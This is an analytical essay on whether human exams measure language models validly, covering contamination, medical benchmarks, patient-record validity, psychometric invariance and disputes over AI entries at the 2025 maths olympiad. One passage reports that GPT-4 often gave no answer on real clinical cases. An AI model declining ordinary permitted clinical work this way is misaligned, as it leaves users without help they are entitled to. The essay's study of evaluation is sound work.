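Results from other countries are similar. All four models that Liu and colleagues tested on Japan's exam scored above 95%. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (da Silva, Roeder and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 94.3% for GPT-5 and 93.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Brazil's 2026 national exam for medical graduates. All ten systems in the main comparison gave the same "wrong" answer to one question, and the examiners later corrected the answer key. Models still trail people on some exams. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the best model score on questions from Indian entrance exams was 83.8%, while experts scored 90%.

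### Why a sample works for people

No exam can cover all of medicine, so examiners rely on a sample. Suppose a candidate could answer 75% of the questions in a very large bank. If she gets n of them at random, her mark has a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25/n).

For 280 questions this is 2.6 percentage points, so her mark will usually fall between 70% and 80%. The formula works equally well for a machine that hasn't already seen the questions.

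But the bank contains only what examiners can turn into exam questions. To draw conclusions about a doctor's work, examiners also rely on facts about people. A graduate who knows the sampled facts usually knows many others, because she learned them in the same lectures and from the same patients. She would probably give the same answer if she were asked next week, or if the patient in the question had a different name. She has also spent years on hospital wards, learning to question patients, examine them and notice when someone looks seriously ill. The exam tests little of this, but almost everyone who takes it has had the training.

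### Questions the model may have seen

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, including many exam questions and their answers. Testers call it contamination when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Suppose a model has seen 30% of an exam's questions and gets 98% of those right, but only 80% of the others. It scores 85.4% overall, but 80% would better predict its score on a new exam. Students practise on old questions too, but they usually learn some medicine from them and forget the exact wording.

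The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this problem in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published on AI Snake Oil soon after GPT-4's launch in 2023. Their best evidence came from the programming site Codeforces. Horace He had pointed out that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be about 1 in 185,000. Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, and its training data ended that month.

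Narayanan and Kapoor had no clean way to sort the questions on professional exams by date, so they couldn't repeat their test there. OpenAI had looked for contamination by taking three random 50-character strings from each question and searching the training data for them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this would miss a question if someone had changed the names and numbers. They also acknowledged evidence against contamination, since the bar exam questions given to GPT-4 seemed to be new, and Microsoft and OpenAI had tested it on medical questions behind a paywall.

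Another of their objections applies even if the model has never seen the exact questions. They argued that any two medical exam questions are more like each other than like the work doctors do. Training on thousands of exam questions could therefore improve a model's exam score much more than its usefulness in a hospital. A new exam would remove the copied questions, but training on similar ones could still give the model this advantage.

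Evidence from new exams suggests that exam questions in the training data explain little of today's medical scores. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 90.9% on Brazil's 2026 exam, whose questions are very unlikely to have been in its training data. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compares four open models' results on several years of Spain's exam for specialist training. They scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher on the 2025 exam, which they had probably not seen, than on the older ones. The researchers note that the 2025 exam may have been easier.

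Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for contamination by showing models only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. A model could do this without having memorised the question, just as a knowledgeable doctor could guess roughly what was asked from the names of four rare skin diseases. Models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. If memory explained the whole difference, it would add about two points to the score of a model that could reconstruct a quarter of the questions. The true effect could be larger, since a model may have seen a question without being able to reconstruct it.

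### Hiding or replacing the right answer

Nananukul and Kejriwal also hid the options and had the models write their own answers, which another model compared with the answer key. Average accuracy for twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Blind guessing can't explain such a large drop, because a candidate who knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 63%. The options must help models in other ways, perhaps by cueing the right answer or making bad ones easier to rule out.

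The largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 points, came from two models that Google had specialised for medicine. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that practice can improve exam performance more than it improves other uses of the same knowledge. But doctors would also score lower without the options, and the researchers didn't measure how much lower. Some questions, such as what to do next for a patient, also have more than one reasonable answer when no options are given.

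In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the correct choice, which left 68 questions. Six models answered the original and altered versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop (points) |
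|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argued that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They concluded that the models relied heavily on familiar answer patterns.

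The drops are real, but that conclusion goes a little too far. A candidate answering the original questions only has to recognise the best option. To answer the changed ones, she has to be confident that the second-best option is wrong, which is harder when several treatments are defensible. Some people would fail the changed questions for the same reason, but the study didn't test any people. It does show that scores on the original questions overstate how well some models can reject a plausible but wrong treatment.

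The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had much smaller drops than the others. DeepSeek-R1 lost only six questions out of 68. The study didn't include GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which might do better, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. The results are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

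### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Exams leave out many things that every candidate can be expected to know. Ernest Davis gave VentureBeat the example of a biology exam, which won't ask whether animals are born, live for a while and die. Anyone who runs a biology lab needs to know this. An examiner can't safely skip such easy questions when testing a machine, or assume that a model that answers one correctly will do so every time.

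*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind from Google. It has 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, layout or the order of clauses but keep the task the same.

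The researchers asked each question six times. If a model got c of the six answers right, the chance that four of them picked at random were all right is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A model with five right answers out of six therefore scores only 5/15, or a third, on that question. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a family gives the chance of getting all sixteen answers right, with four tries at each question.

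The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but on average they got all sixteen answers right for only 86% of questions. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right for only 61% of questions. The best models do better than that because they make most of their errors on a few questions and answer the rest correctly every time.

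Repeating a question made almost no difference for the highest-scoring model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to get the same question right four times. Including the variants lowered its score to 92.4%, because a small change to a question could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Examiners who run a model several times on the same exam would miss most of this problem.

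These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. About three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, but most licensing questions are text. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person saw a question only once and nobody tried the variants, so we don't know how people would do on the sixteen-answer measure.

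Medical exams also provide some evidence about consistency. Da Silva and colleagues gave the ten systems in their main comparison Brazil's exam five times each, shuffling the questions and options, and the total scores barely changed. GPT-5 varied the most, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. But a model could score 94 out of 100 every time and still get a different six questions wrong on each run. The researchers also used a setting that makes the models' output less random, and chatbot users usually can't control that setting.

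Translation makes a much bigger difference. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, tested four fast models that give a probability for each answer option without writing out any reasoning. On 1,089 medical exam questions, all four did best in English. One model's accuracy fell from 93% in English to 54% in Yoruba, a West African language. A doctor fluent in both languages would know roughly the same medicine in each, so examiners rarely need to test her twice. A hospital in Nigeria that relied on the model's English score could badly overestimate its accuracy in Yoruba.

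### From exam questions to patient records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested whether MedQA scores predict performance on real cases, using records from a large academic medical centre. For each exam question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten clinical notes with the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. They then compared the models' accuracy on the questions with their accuracy on the matching cases.

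GPT-4 scored 71% on MedQA but only 28% on real cases from patients' records. Llama 3 scored lower on MedQA (54%) but higher on the real cases (48%). A hospital that chose between the two models by exam score would have picked the one that did worse on real cases.

The researchers also calculated how often a model got the real cases right when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. For GPT-4 this was 29%. Combined with its overall scores, this implies that it got about 26% of the real cases right when it had answered the exam question wrongly, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting how it would do on the matching cases. For Llama 3, the same figures were 56% after a right answer and about 39% after a wrong one. Its exam answers had some predictive value, though far less than a hospital would want.

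GPT-4's low score doesn't reflect medical knowledge alone, partly because it often gave no answer to the real cases and each refusal scored zero. Matching cases by diagnosis is also imprecise, since two patients with pneumonia can need quite different decisions. The models are now old, and no doctors took the same test. The method is more valuable than these numbers because a hospital can repeat it with any new model.

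Alaa and colleagues also found that real notes mention many more medical concepts than exam questions do. An exam question mostly includes what the candidate needs, while a patient's record may contain years of irrelevant detail. Junior doctors learn on the wards to pick out the important parts. An examiner can assume that a candidate has had this practice, but anyone evaluating a model has to test for the skill.

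### When patients ask the questions

An exam question also leaves out the conversation in which a doctor finds out what is wrong. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford, tested what happens when members of the public have that conversation with a model. In the study, 1,298 UK adults each read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

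When given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. These users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

The transcripts show where information was lost. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, 26 percentage points lower than when the models had the full description. People often left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. A good doctor would have asked about the missing details. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them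 correct, and people weren't good at choosing among them.

Inconsistent answers from the model were also a problem. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam scores did not predict these problems. The researchers tested the same models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the trial. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer. Replacing the human participants with another language model, a cheaper form of testing, didn't predict the results well either. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results varied much less.

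The comparison between 94.9% and 34.5% can make the models look better on their own than they were. Even with the full description, they chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases. A model could therefore identify the probable condition and still misjudge its urgency, even with no patient involved.

The trial took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking questions and explaining their advice. The participants were also reading about an illness instead of suffering from one. A frightened patient might describe her symptoms less clearly, or know details that no written description would include.

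### Where models do well in practice

In more recent studies, model performance differs widely between clinical tasks. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that all 21 models in the Mass General Brigham study described earlier did poorly at the start of a case, but each named the final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had the relevant facts.

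Yang and colleagues compared their fast models with other systems and with clinicians on a much wider range of work. The best one had a near-perfect score on MedQA, measured by how well its probabilities separated right options from wrong ones. But it chose the correct urgency level for only 56% of emergency patients, while triage nurses did so for 85%. On CT scans, the best model was barely better than chance at detecting a blood clot in the lungs.

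The same study found useful abilities that an exam score wouldn't show. The models were nearly perfect at identifying findings already described in chest X-ray reports. On 13 of 26 text tasks, the best model matched or beat the best published result without any training for the task. It worked out the size and spread of lung tumours from CT reports with 78% accuracy, compared with 67% for models other researchers had trained to do this. Clinicians or other experts did better than the best model on six of the ten tasks with a human comparison.

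The study tested models built for speed. Versions that write out their answers scored three to five percentage points higher on average, so the study probably understates what slower models can do. Reading reports is also a large part of hospital work, and a department that needs to sort thousands of them could benefit from a model even if it would never let that model run triage.

Bean and colleagues cite an experiment on diagnosis in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. If that result is right, the model had useful knowledge that the doctors didn't use, much as happened with the members of the public in Oxford. Better training or a better interface might help both doctors and the public, but a higher exam score probably wouldn't.

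### A better sample of a doctor's work

Scoring whole cases would be a modest improvement. Treating a patient involves a series of decisions, and *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* argues that marking each question separately can overstate how well a model handles the whole series. If a case needs five decisions and a model independently gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. Requiring every decision to be right would be too strict for some purposes, since doctors can often correct an early mistake when new test results arrive.

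Fresh questions would help with contamination. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose questions can be regenerated, so that a model can't simply memorise a fixed set. But new questions in the same format would still favour models that have been trained on exam questions.

Alaa and colleagues would keep public benchmarks, because they are cheap and any researcher can use them, but would have hospitals check each one against their own patient records. A hospital could do this on its own computers and publish only the result, so the records would never leave the hospital. Others would rather skip the benchmark and measure whether a model improves doctors' decisions. That is closer to what patients care about, but it requires a hospital willing to use the model, and few researchers have access to one. A review that Yang and colleagues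 cite found that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in health care used real patient data, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge with material such as licensing questions.

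## Testing whether a score means the same for people and machines

Hospital records can show whether a model's exam score predicts its work outside the exam. Statisticians can also examine which exam questions each candidate got right. A student and a model may both score 70 out of 100 by getting very different questions right, so the score may not measure the same ability in both. Testing bodies have long used statistical methods to check that an exam works the same way for men and women, or for native speakers and people sitting it in a second language. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models.

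### A model of a single answer

Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain the check with a standard model of how ability affects a score:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Xᵢ is a candidate's score on question i, and ξ is the candidate's ability, which nobody can observe directly. If we set average ability at ξ = 0, the intercept αᵢ is an average candidate's expected score on the question. The loading λᵢ is the number of points that each additional unit of ability adds to the expected score. Everything else that affects the answer, such as a lucky guess or a misread word, goes into εᵢ, which averages zero.

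Suppose an essay question is worth ten points, with α = 5 and λ = 1.5. An average student can expect 5 points, and a student one unit above average can expect 6.5. If markers give machines an extra 1.5 points for tidy prose, α rises to 6.5 for machines, and an average machine gets the same mark as the better student. The loading λ can differ too. If every machine has memorised a perfect essay, they all score ten, so λ is zero for machines and the question no longer separates able machines from weak ones.

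An exam has measurement invariance if people and machines of equal ability have the same chance of getting each possible score. Formally,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where F is the distribution of scores, y is a level of ability and g is the group a candidate belongs to. In the model above, this means that α, λ and the spread of ε are the same for both groups. Researchers often settle for less. Equal loadings are enough to compare the gap between two students with the gap between two machines. To compare a student with a machine, researchers also need equal intercepts, since otherwise a bonus for tidy prose could explain the difference between them.

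To test this, researchers fit the model to both groups' answers, once with separate values of α and λ for each group and once with shared values. If the model fits much worse with shared values, the researchers reject invariance.

This test can fail to detect that a machine has trained on the exam questions. Suppose the training raises the machine's expected score on every question by as much as c extra units of ability would. Its score on question i is then αᵢ + λᵢ(ξ + c) + εᵢ, the same as for a candidate with ability ξ + c. The test compares questions with one another, so it can detect training that helped on only some of them.

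### Equal totals from different answers

A question shows differential item functioning if candidates from two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. In practice, researchers usually match candidates by their exam scores.

Suppose an exam for electricians has six questions on rarely used wiring rules, 13 on circuit diagrams, and many others on which people and models do equally well. Among candidates with equal totals, people get each rare-rule question right 30% of the time and models 95%. People get each diagram question right 90% of the time and models 60%. Over these 19 questions, people average 6 × 0.30 + 13 × 0.90 = 13.5 points, and models average 6 × 0.95 + 13 × 0.60 = 13.5.

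The next year, the examiners set 13 rare-rule questions and six diagram questions. The same people now average 9.3 points and the same models about 16, so a tie has become a gap of more than six points although neither group has changed. Examiners can vary the mix of questions a little without much harm when all the candidates are human, because people who know the rare rules can usually read the diagrams too.

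Differential item functioning doesn't prove that a question is unfair. Electricians have to read circuit diagrams, so an examiner has good reason to keep questions that use them, even if models lose points on them. If the exam is meant to test only knowledge of the wiring rules, the diagrams add construct-irrelevant variance. In either case, separate scores for rules and diagrams would be more informative than the total.

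### Chemistry students and chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues looked for such questions in two real tests: a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students, and the 40-question mathematics section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. They gave both tests 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

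For each question, they used logistic regression to predict the chance P of a correct answer:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG.

R is the candidate's score on all the other questions, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, a student and a chatbot with the same R are equally likely to answer the question correctly. A non-zero β₂ means one group has an advantage, and β₃ allows that advantage to grow, shrink or reverse as R rises.

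The method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 mathematics questions. To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. On the mathematics entrance exam, the method flagged nothing in any run. On the chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged three questions that barely separated strong students from weak ones, including one of the ten it had flagged for chatbots. The other results look fairly reliable. An older, simpler method flagged many more questions and gave more false alarms.

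The table shows the percentage of each group that answered eight of the flagged chemistry questions correctly.

| Question | Main demand | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Knowing that table salt consists of ions | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| 16 | Tracking a solution's concentration through several stages | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| 17 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole system | 48.4% | 97.9% |
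| 19 | Assigning oxidation states | 37.4% | 80.2% |
| 6 | Interpreting pictures of particles in solution | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| 7 | Interpreting pictures of particles in solution | 96.8% | 66.7% |
| 14 | Calculating a mass from a gas volume | 82.7% | 45.8% |
| 15 | Seeing what "the same conditions" implies about gases | 78.3% | 36.5% |

Students and chatbots had similar average scores on the test, about 71% and 76%, but knowing which questions students found hard would tell you almost nothing about which ones chatbots found hard. When all 22 questions are ranked from easiest to hardest for each group, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.05.

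Two chemistry experts studied the flagged questions and concluded that chatbots do well when they can apply a formal rule, and badly with pictures, implied meanings and long calculations. The evidence about long calculations is weak. Questions 14 and 16 both require several steps, but chatbots did badly on 14 and far better than students on 16. The experts also knew which group each question favoured before they explained why, and they didn't compare the flagged questions with the rest.

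Both tests included figures and formulas, and half of the chatbots were from an older generation. The latest models might get different questions wrong, which would be another reason not to expect one fixed relation between human and machine scores.

### Which questions are hard?

For questions marked right or wrong, testers usually replace the linear model with item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer as a curve. A common version is

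P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The Rasch model, a simpler version, gives every question the same discrimination.

With a = 1, a student of average ability (θ = 0) has an 88% chance of getting an easy question (b = −2) right and a 12% chance of getting a hard one (b = 2) right. She is therefore about 55 times as likely to get only the easy question right as to get only the hard one right. The student model fits a candidate's answers badly if the candidate keeps missing easy questions and solving hard ones, even if the total score is ordinary.

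Researchers have used this to catch cheating. Zeinfeld and colleagues cite two such studies, one by Sorenson and Hanson on general chemistry exams and one by Strugatski and Alexandron on multiple-choice tests. To the extent that these methods can tell chatbots' answers from students', the exam doesn't work quite the same way for both.

Other researchers hope that questions that are hard for students will also be hard for models, because test-makers could then try out new questions on models instead of paying people to answer them. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that the order of difficulty is partly the same for models and students, but the actual levels are not. In one study, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam.

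A more capable model can be a worse stand-in for students. In another study in that review, researchers told models to answer science questions like students of a given ability, and measured how reliably accuracy rose with the requested ability. GPT-3.5 scored 0.86, while GPT-4, the stronger reasoner, scored 0.74. A model that can answer the questions correctly may have trouble reproducing a weak student's mistakes.

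A question's statistical properties can differ even between two sets of machine answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' answers to the same school mathematics problems in several languages. A problem's discrimination, or how well it separates strong models from weak ones, had an average correlation of only 0.10 between pairs of languages, and the correlation was slightly negative for English and Japanese. The paper attributes this to the wording of each version. Some of the variation may be noise, since discrimination is hard to estimate from a modest number of models. Still, if translation can change a problem's discrimination, it would be rash to assume that a value of λ estimated from students also holds for machines.

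### One general ability, or just bigger models?

Researchers have looked in language models for something like the general factor of human psychology. They collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and ask how few underlying abilities could reproduce the correlations between benchmarks.

Suppose researchers test models on ten benchmarks and scale the scores on each to a variance of 1, for a total variance of ten. If one factor explains 75% of the variance, it accounts for 7.5 of the ten. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r, then 1 + 9r = 7.5, so r is about 0.72, and a model that does well on one benchmark will usually do well on the others.

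*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues) analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found that a small number of factors captured most of the pattern in the scores. This suggests that many benchmarks are partly redundant and that a developer could learn nearly as much from fewer of them. Calling the largest factor "general intelligence" would go further than this finding.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that such factors often track model size. A large model tends to do better than a small one at law, arithmetic and French, so the scores correlate whether or not the three tasks have anything else in common. Similarly, if children aged five to fifteen took ten school tests, the older children would do better on nearly everything, and the largest factor would mostly reflect age.

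Teachers could compare children of the same age, and researchers can do the equivalent for models. Suppose a law benchmark and an arithmetic benchmark have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between law and arithmetic is

(0.80 − 0.85²)/(1 − 0.85²) = 0.28.

Most of the apparent connection between the two subjects came from size.

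Larger models often are better at arithmetic, so an analysis that simply removed the effect of size would leave out a real cause. Kearns's statistical model instead lets size affect a few abilities, which in turn affect the scores, and it allows for measurement error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the usual factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws, which condense known benchmark scores into a few numbers and predict new scores from those.

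*AI Cartography* (2026) tests six theories of how abilities are organised against models' answers. This is more demanding than extracting a factor and naming it afterwards, because each theory specifies in advance which questions should go together. But if all six leave out model size, the best of them may still describe the models' size better than their reasoning.

### Why related models make a poor sample

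All these methods need a sample of candidates. It is clear whom to sample for an exam taken by high school students, but not for language models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a handful of originals. Counting them as 4,500 independent candidates would greatly overstate the size of the sample.

Repeated runs of one model have the same problem. If there are n answers in all and m from each model, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same model, the sample is worth about

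n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent candidates. The chemistry study had 120 sets of chatbot answers, 20 from each of six models. If ρ were 0.8, they would be worth about seven candidates. The large gaps on particular questions would remain, but they would be evidence about those six chatbots rather than about language models in general.

Sühr and colleagues tested invariance directly, using a personality questionnaire instead of an exam. In a sample of 470 people, the statement "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to it. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained only about 6% of the variation.

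This shows that runs of GPT-4 can't be treated like a sample of people, but it shows little else. The human loading describes differences between people, while the 100 runs came from one model and differed mostly by chance. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times probably wouldn't reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable.

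*Personality Without Persons?* compares different models and still doesn't find the human pattern. Four of the five traits merged into one, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Factor analysis has little to explain when candidates barely differ. Similarly, if every model in a sample gets a perfect score on an exam, nobody can calculate a loading for any question.

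Researchers who test models have some advantages over psychologists. They can give one model thousands of tests without fatigue affecting the results, change a single word in a question and ask again, or train two models on the same data. These experiments could show what causes a score to change, which would be more useful than analyzing correlations among models that happen to be on a leaderboard.

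### Should researchers stop using human tests?

Sühr and colleagues argue against interpreting models' scores on human tests as measures of human traits such as intelligence. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor might display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to develop tests of traits that matter in AI systems and check that those tests work.

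They argue that an average score close to the human one is weak evidence of a shared trait. On the personality questionnaire, human averages run from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the statements are reversed, so a model that answers "strongly agree" to everything averages 3, which is within that range. A model is less likely to match human scores by accident on an exam, but the chemistry results show that similar totals can still come from different abilities.

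Their position is narrower than their title suggests. They think benchmarks are useful for ranking models, and cite evidence that when researchers rebuilt two popular image tests with new pictures, accuracy changed but the ranking of models stayed much the same. They add that such rankings are stable only when the models trained on the same data, and people and models never train on the same data. So a model that beats students on one exam may lose to them on another.

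The main weakness of their proposal is that a test of invariance needs a well-defined population, and nobody has defined one for language models. Requiring the test before anyone can speak of a model's "reasoning" could therefore delay such claims for a long time. Sühr and colleagues recognise this and suggest that researchers may need methods that don't require a population.

Salaudeen and colleagues would let people use imperfect tests and adjust their claims to the evidence. They ask whether a claim is about something observable, whether the test measured that thing, and whether the inference depends on an unobserved ability. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a chatbot that gets 76% on one chemistry test will do about as well on similar tests. The publisher can give it more of them, and doesn't need to know whether λ is the same for students. But the claim that the chatbot understands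 chemistry like a student with the same mark depends on an unobserved ability, and the question-by-question results are strong evidence against that claim.

Olawale Salaudeen is also a co-author of the paper with the heart-rate monitor, and the two positions are compatible. They differ in practice over what to do with the exams we already have. Matching claims to evidence seems the better policy for most users, since a hospital or a school rarely needs a theory of machine intelligence to choose a product. It works less well in public discussion, where people easily mistake a limited claim about chemistry questions for a claim about understanding chemistry.

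Freiesleben wants to keep words like "reasoning", but only with a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities. Researchers would set out the expected relations before writing the benchmark. They would then check whether reasoning scores correlate with working memory, as the human theory predicts, and not with emotional intelligence, which the theory treats as separate. If a model scores high on reasoning but low on working memory, either a benchmark is faulty or reasoning relates differently to other abilities in machines. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

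Kearns's warning makes this programme harder. If larger models are better at nearly everything, a reasoning benchmark may correlate with an emotional intelligence benchmark even when both are well designed. Researchers who blamed the benchmarks would spend years repairing tests that weren't broken. To avoid this, researchers would need to control for model size before checking the expected relations, but companies often don't publish the size of their best models.

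A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it, so someone who only wants the proof can check it without asking what ability produced it. But to predict whether the machine will prove the next theorem, we need to know which of its past successes resemble the new problem, and a theory of human ability may be a poor guide to that.

### When the conditions hide an ability

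Much of this criticism suggests that human exams overstate what machines can do. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in the other direction in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Performance is what a candidate does on a particular occasion, and competence is what the candidate knows or can do. A candidate may perform poorly because of the test conditions rather than a lack of competence.

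Firestone recommended giving people and machines similar constraints, or adapting the task to each, before drawing conclusions from a difference in their performance. One example comes from image recognition. Researchers had found odd patterns that image classifiers labelled as familiar objects, and people took this as proof that the machines saw nothing like we do. But the classifiers had to pick a label from a fixed list, whereas a person can say that some stripes merely look like a school bus. When experimenters made people choose from the classifier's labels too, they often picked the same one as the classifier.

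In the chemistry study, Zeinfeld and colleagues attached the whole test as a PDF, asked each chatbot for a list of final answers, and counted skipped questions as wrong. A chatbot might have understood the chemistry but misread a picture in the PDF. The researchers could test this by describing the pictures in words or by asking one question at a time. If the gap on questions 6 and 7 disappeared, the problem would have been the images rather than the chemistry. They should try the same changes on students, because describing the pictures might make the questions easier for them too.

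Too much help makes the test unfair. To describe a picture of dissolved particles, the describer may have to decide which particles matter, and the question may be testing that choice. A teacher who uploads worksheets as PDFs may also care more about a chatbot's performance than its competence, because if it misreads a poor copy of a diagram, her students get the wrong answer even if it would have understood a better copy.

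## Rules and disclosure for machine entrants

Test conditions can make a machine look more or less able than it is. Organisers set the conditions for human candidates and invigilators enforce them, but AI developers have mostly chosen their own. This caused considerable trouble at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The dispute over marking in 2025

Google DeepMind said that IMO coordinators, the olympiad's markers, had "officially graded and certified" its gold-medal result, using the same criteria as for pupils. According to a note at the end of Luong and Lockhart's announcement, the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but its review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs.

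Some of the graders who marked the pupils' scripts objected to the word "official". In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer who helped set and grade the problems, called such claims "misrepresentations at best". Employees of one AI company had brought laptops to a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. sragavan99 argued that consulting a couple of graders is very different from submitting work through a channel that the chief markers endorse. Other coordinators complained that there were no agreed rules for AI entries.

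Ordinary coordination takes much longer. Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes spending most of a day with his team on the first draft of one problem's marking scheme. In 2025 he read about a hundred scripts for another problem, whose marking scheme was so strict that he called over the problem's chief marker several times to assure national leaders that he was applying it correctly.

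This care matters most for incomplete proofs. A complete proof earns seven points under any reasonable scheme, and both companies published theirs for anyone to check, so the dispute is a weak reason to doubt their 35 points. The larger problem is that even official graders assess only the answers, not how the system produced them.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained why this matters in a post that both coordinators recommend. He imagined a team leader who gives her pupils days instead of hours, rewrites the questions in a form they find easier, and lets them use computers and textbooks. All six pupils work together, and she hands in only their best answer. If none is good enough, she silently withdraws the team. The pupils still write every solution, but a team that would normally miss a bronze medal might win gold.

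Earlier sections described most of these changes. AlphaProof had up to three days and problems that people had translated for it, Huawei's system had mathematical software, and Cline kept the best of several runs. Silent withdrawal is harder to detect. Suppose ten companies each independently have a 20% chance of a gold-medal score, and only those that succeed announce their results. The chance of at least one announcement is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the public doesn't hear about the failures.

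Chen thinks medal comparisons between people and computers distract more than they help. In 2025, 45 pupils tied on 35 points because the first five problems were unusually accessible and the sixth was very hard. The exam would therefore have given little information about how a system does on problems of intermediate difficulty, even under perfect conditions.

### Rules at three olympiads

The informatics olympiad began in Bolivia about a week after the IMO ended. According to the minutes of the IOI International Committee, its president told members that sponsorship talks had led to invitations for AI companies. One company would compete on site and two remotely, starting an hour after the pupils. Nobody had signed an agreement, and one member warned of the backlash at the IMO.

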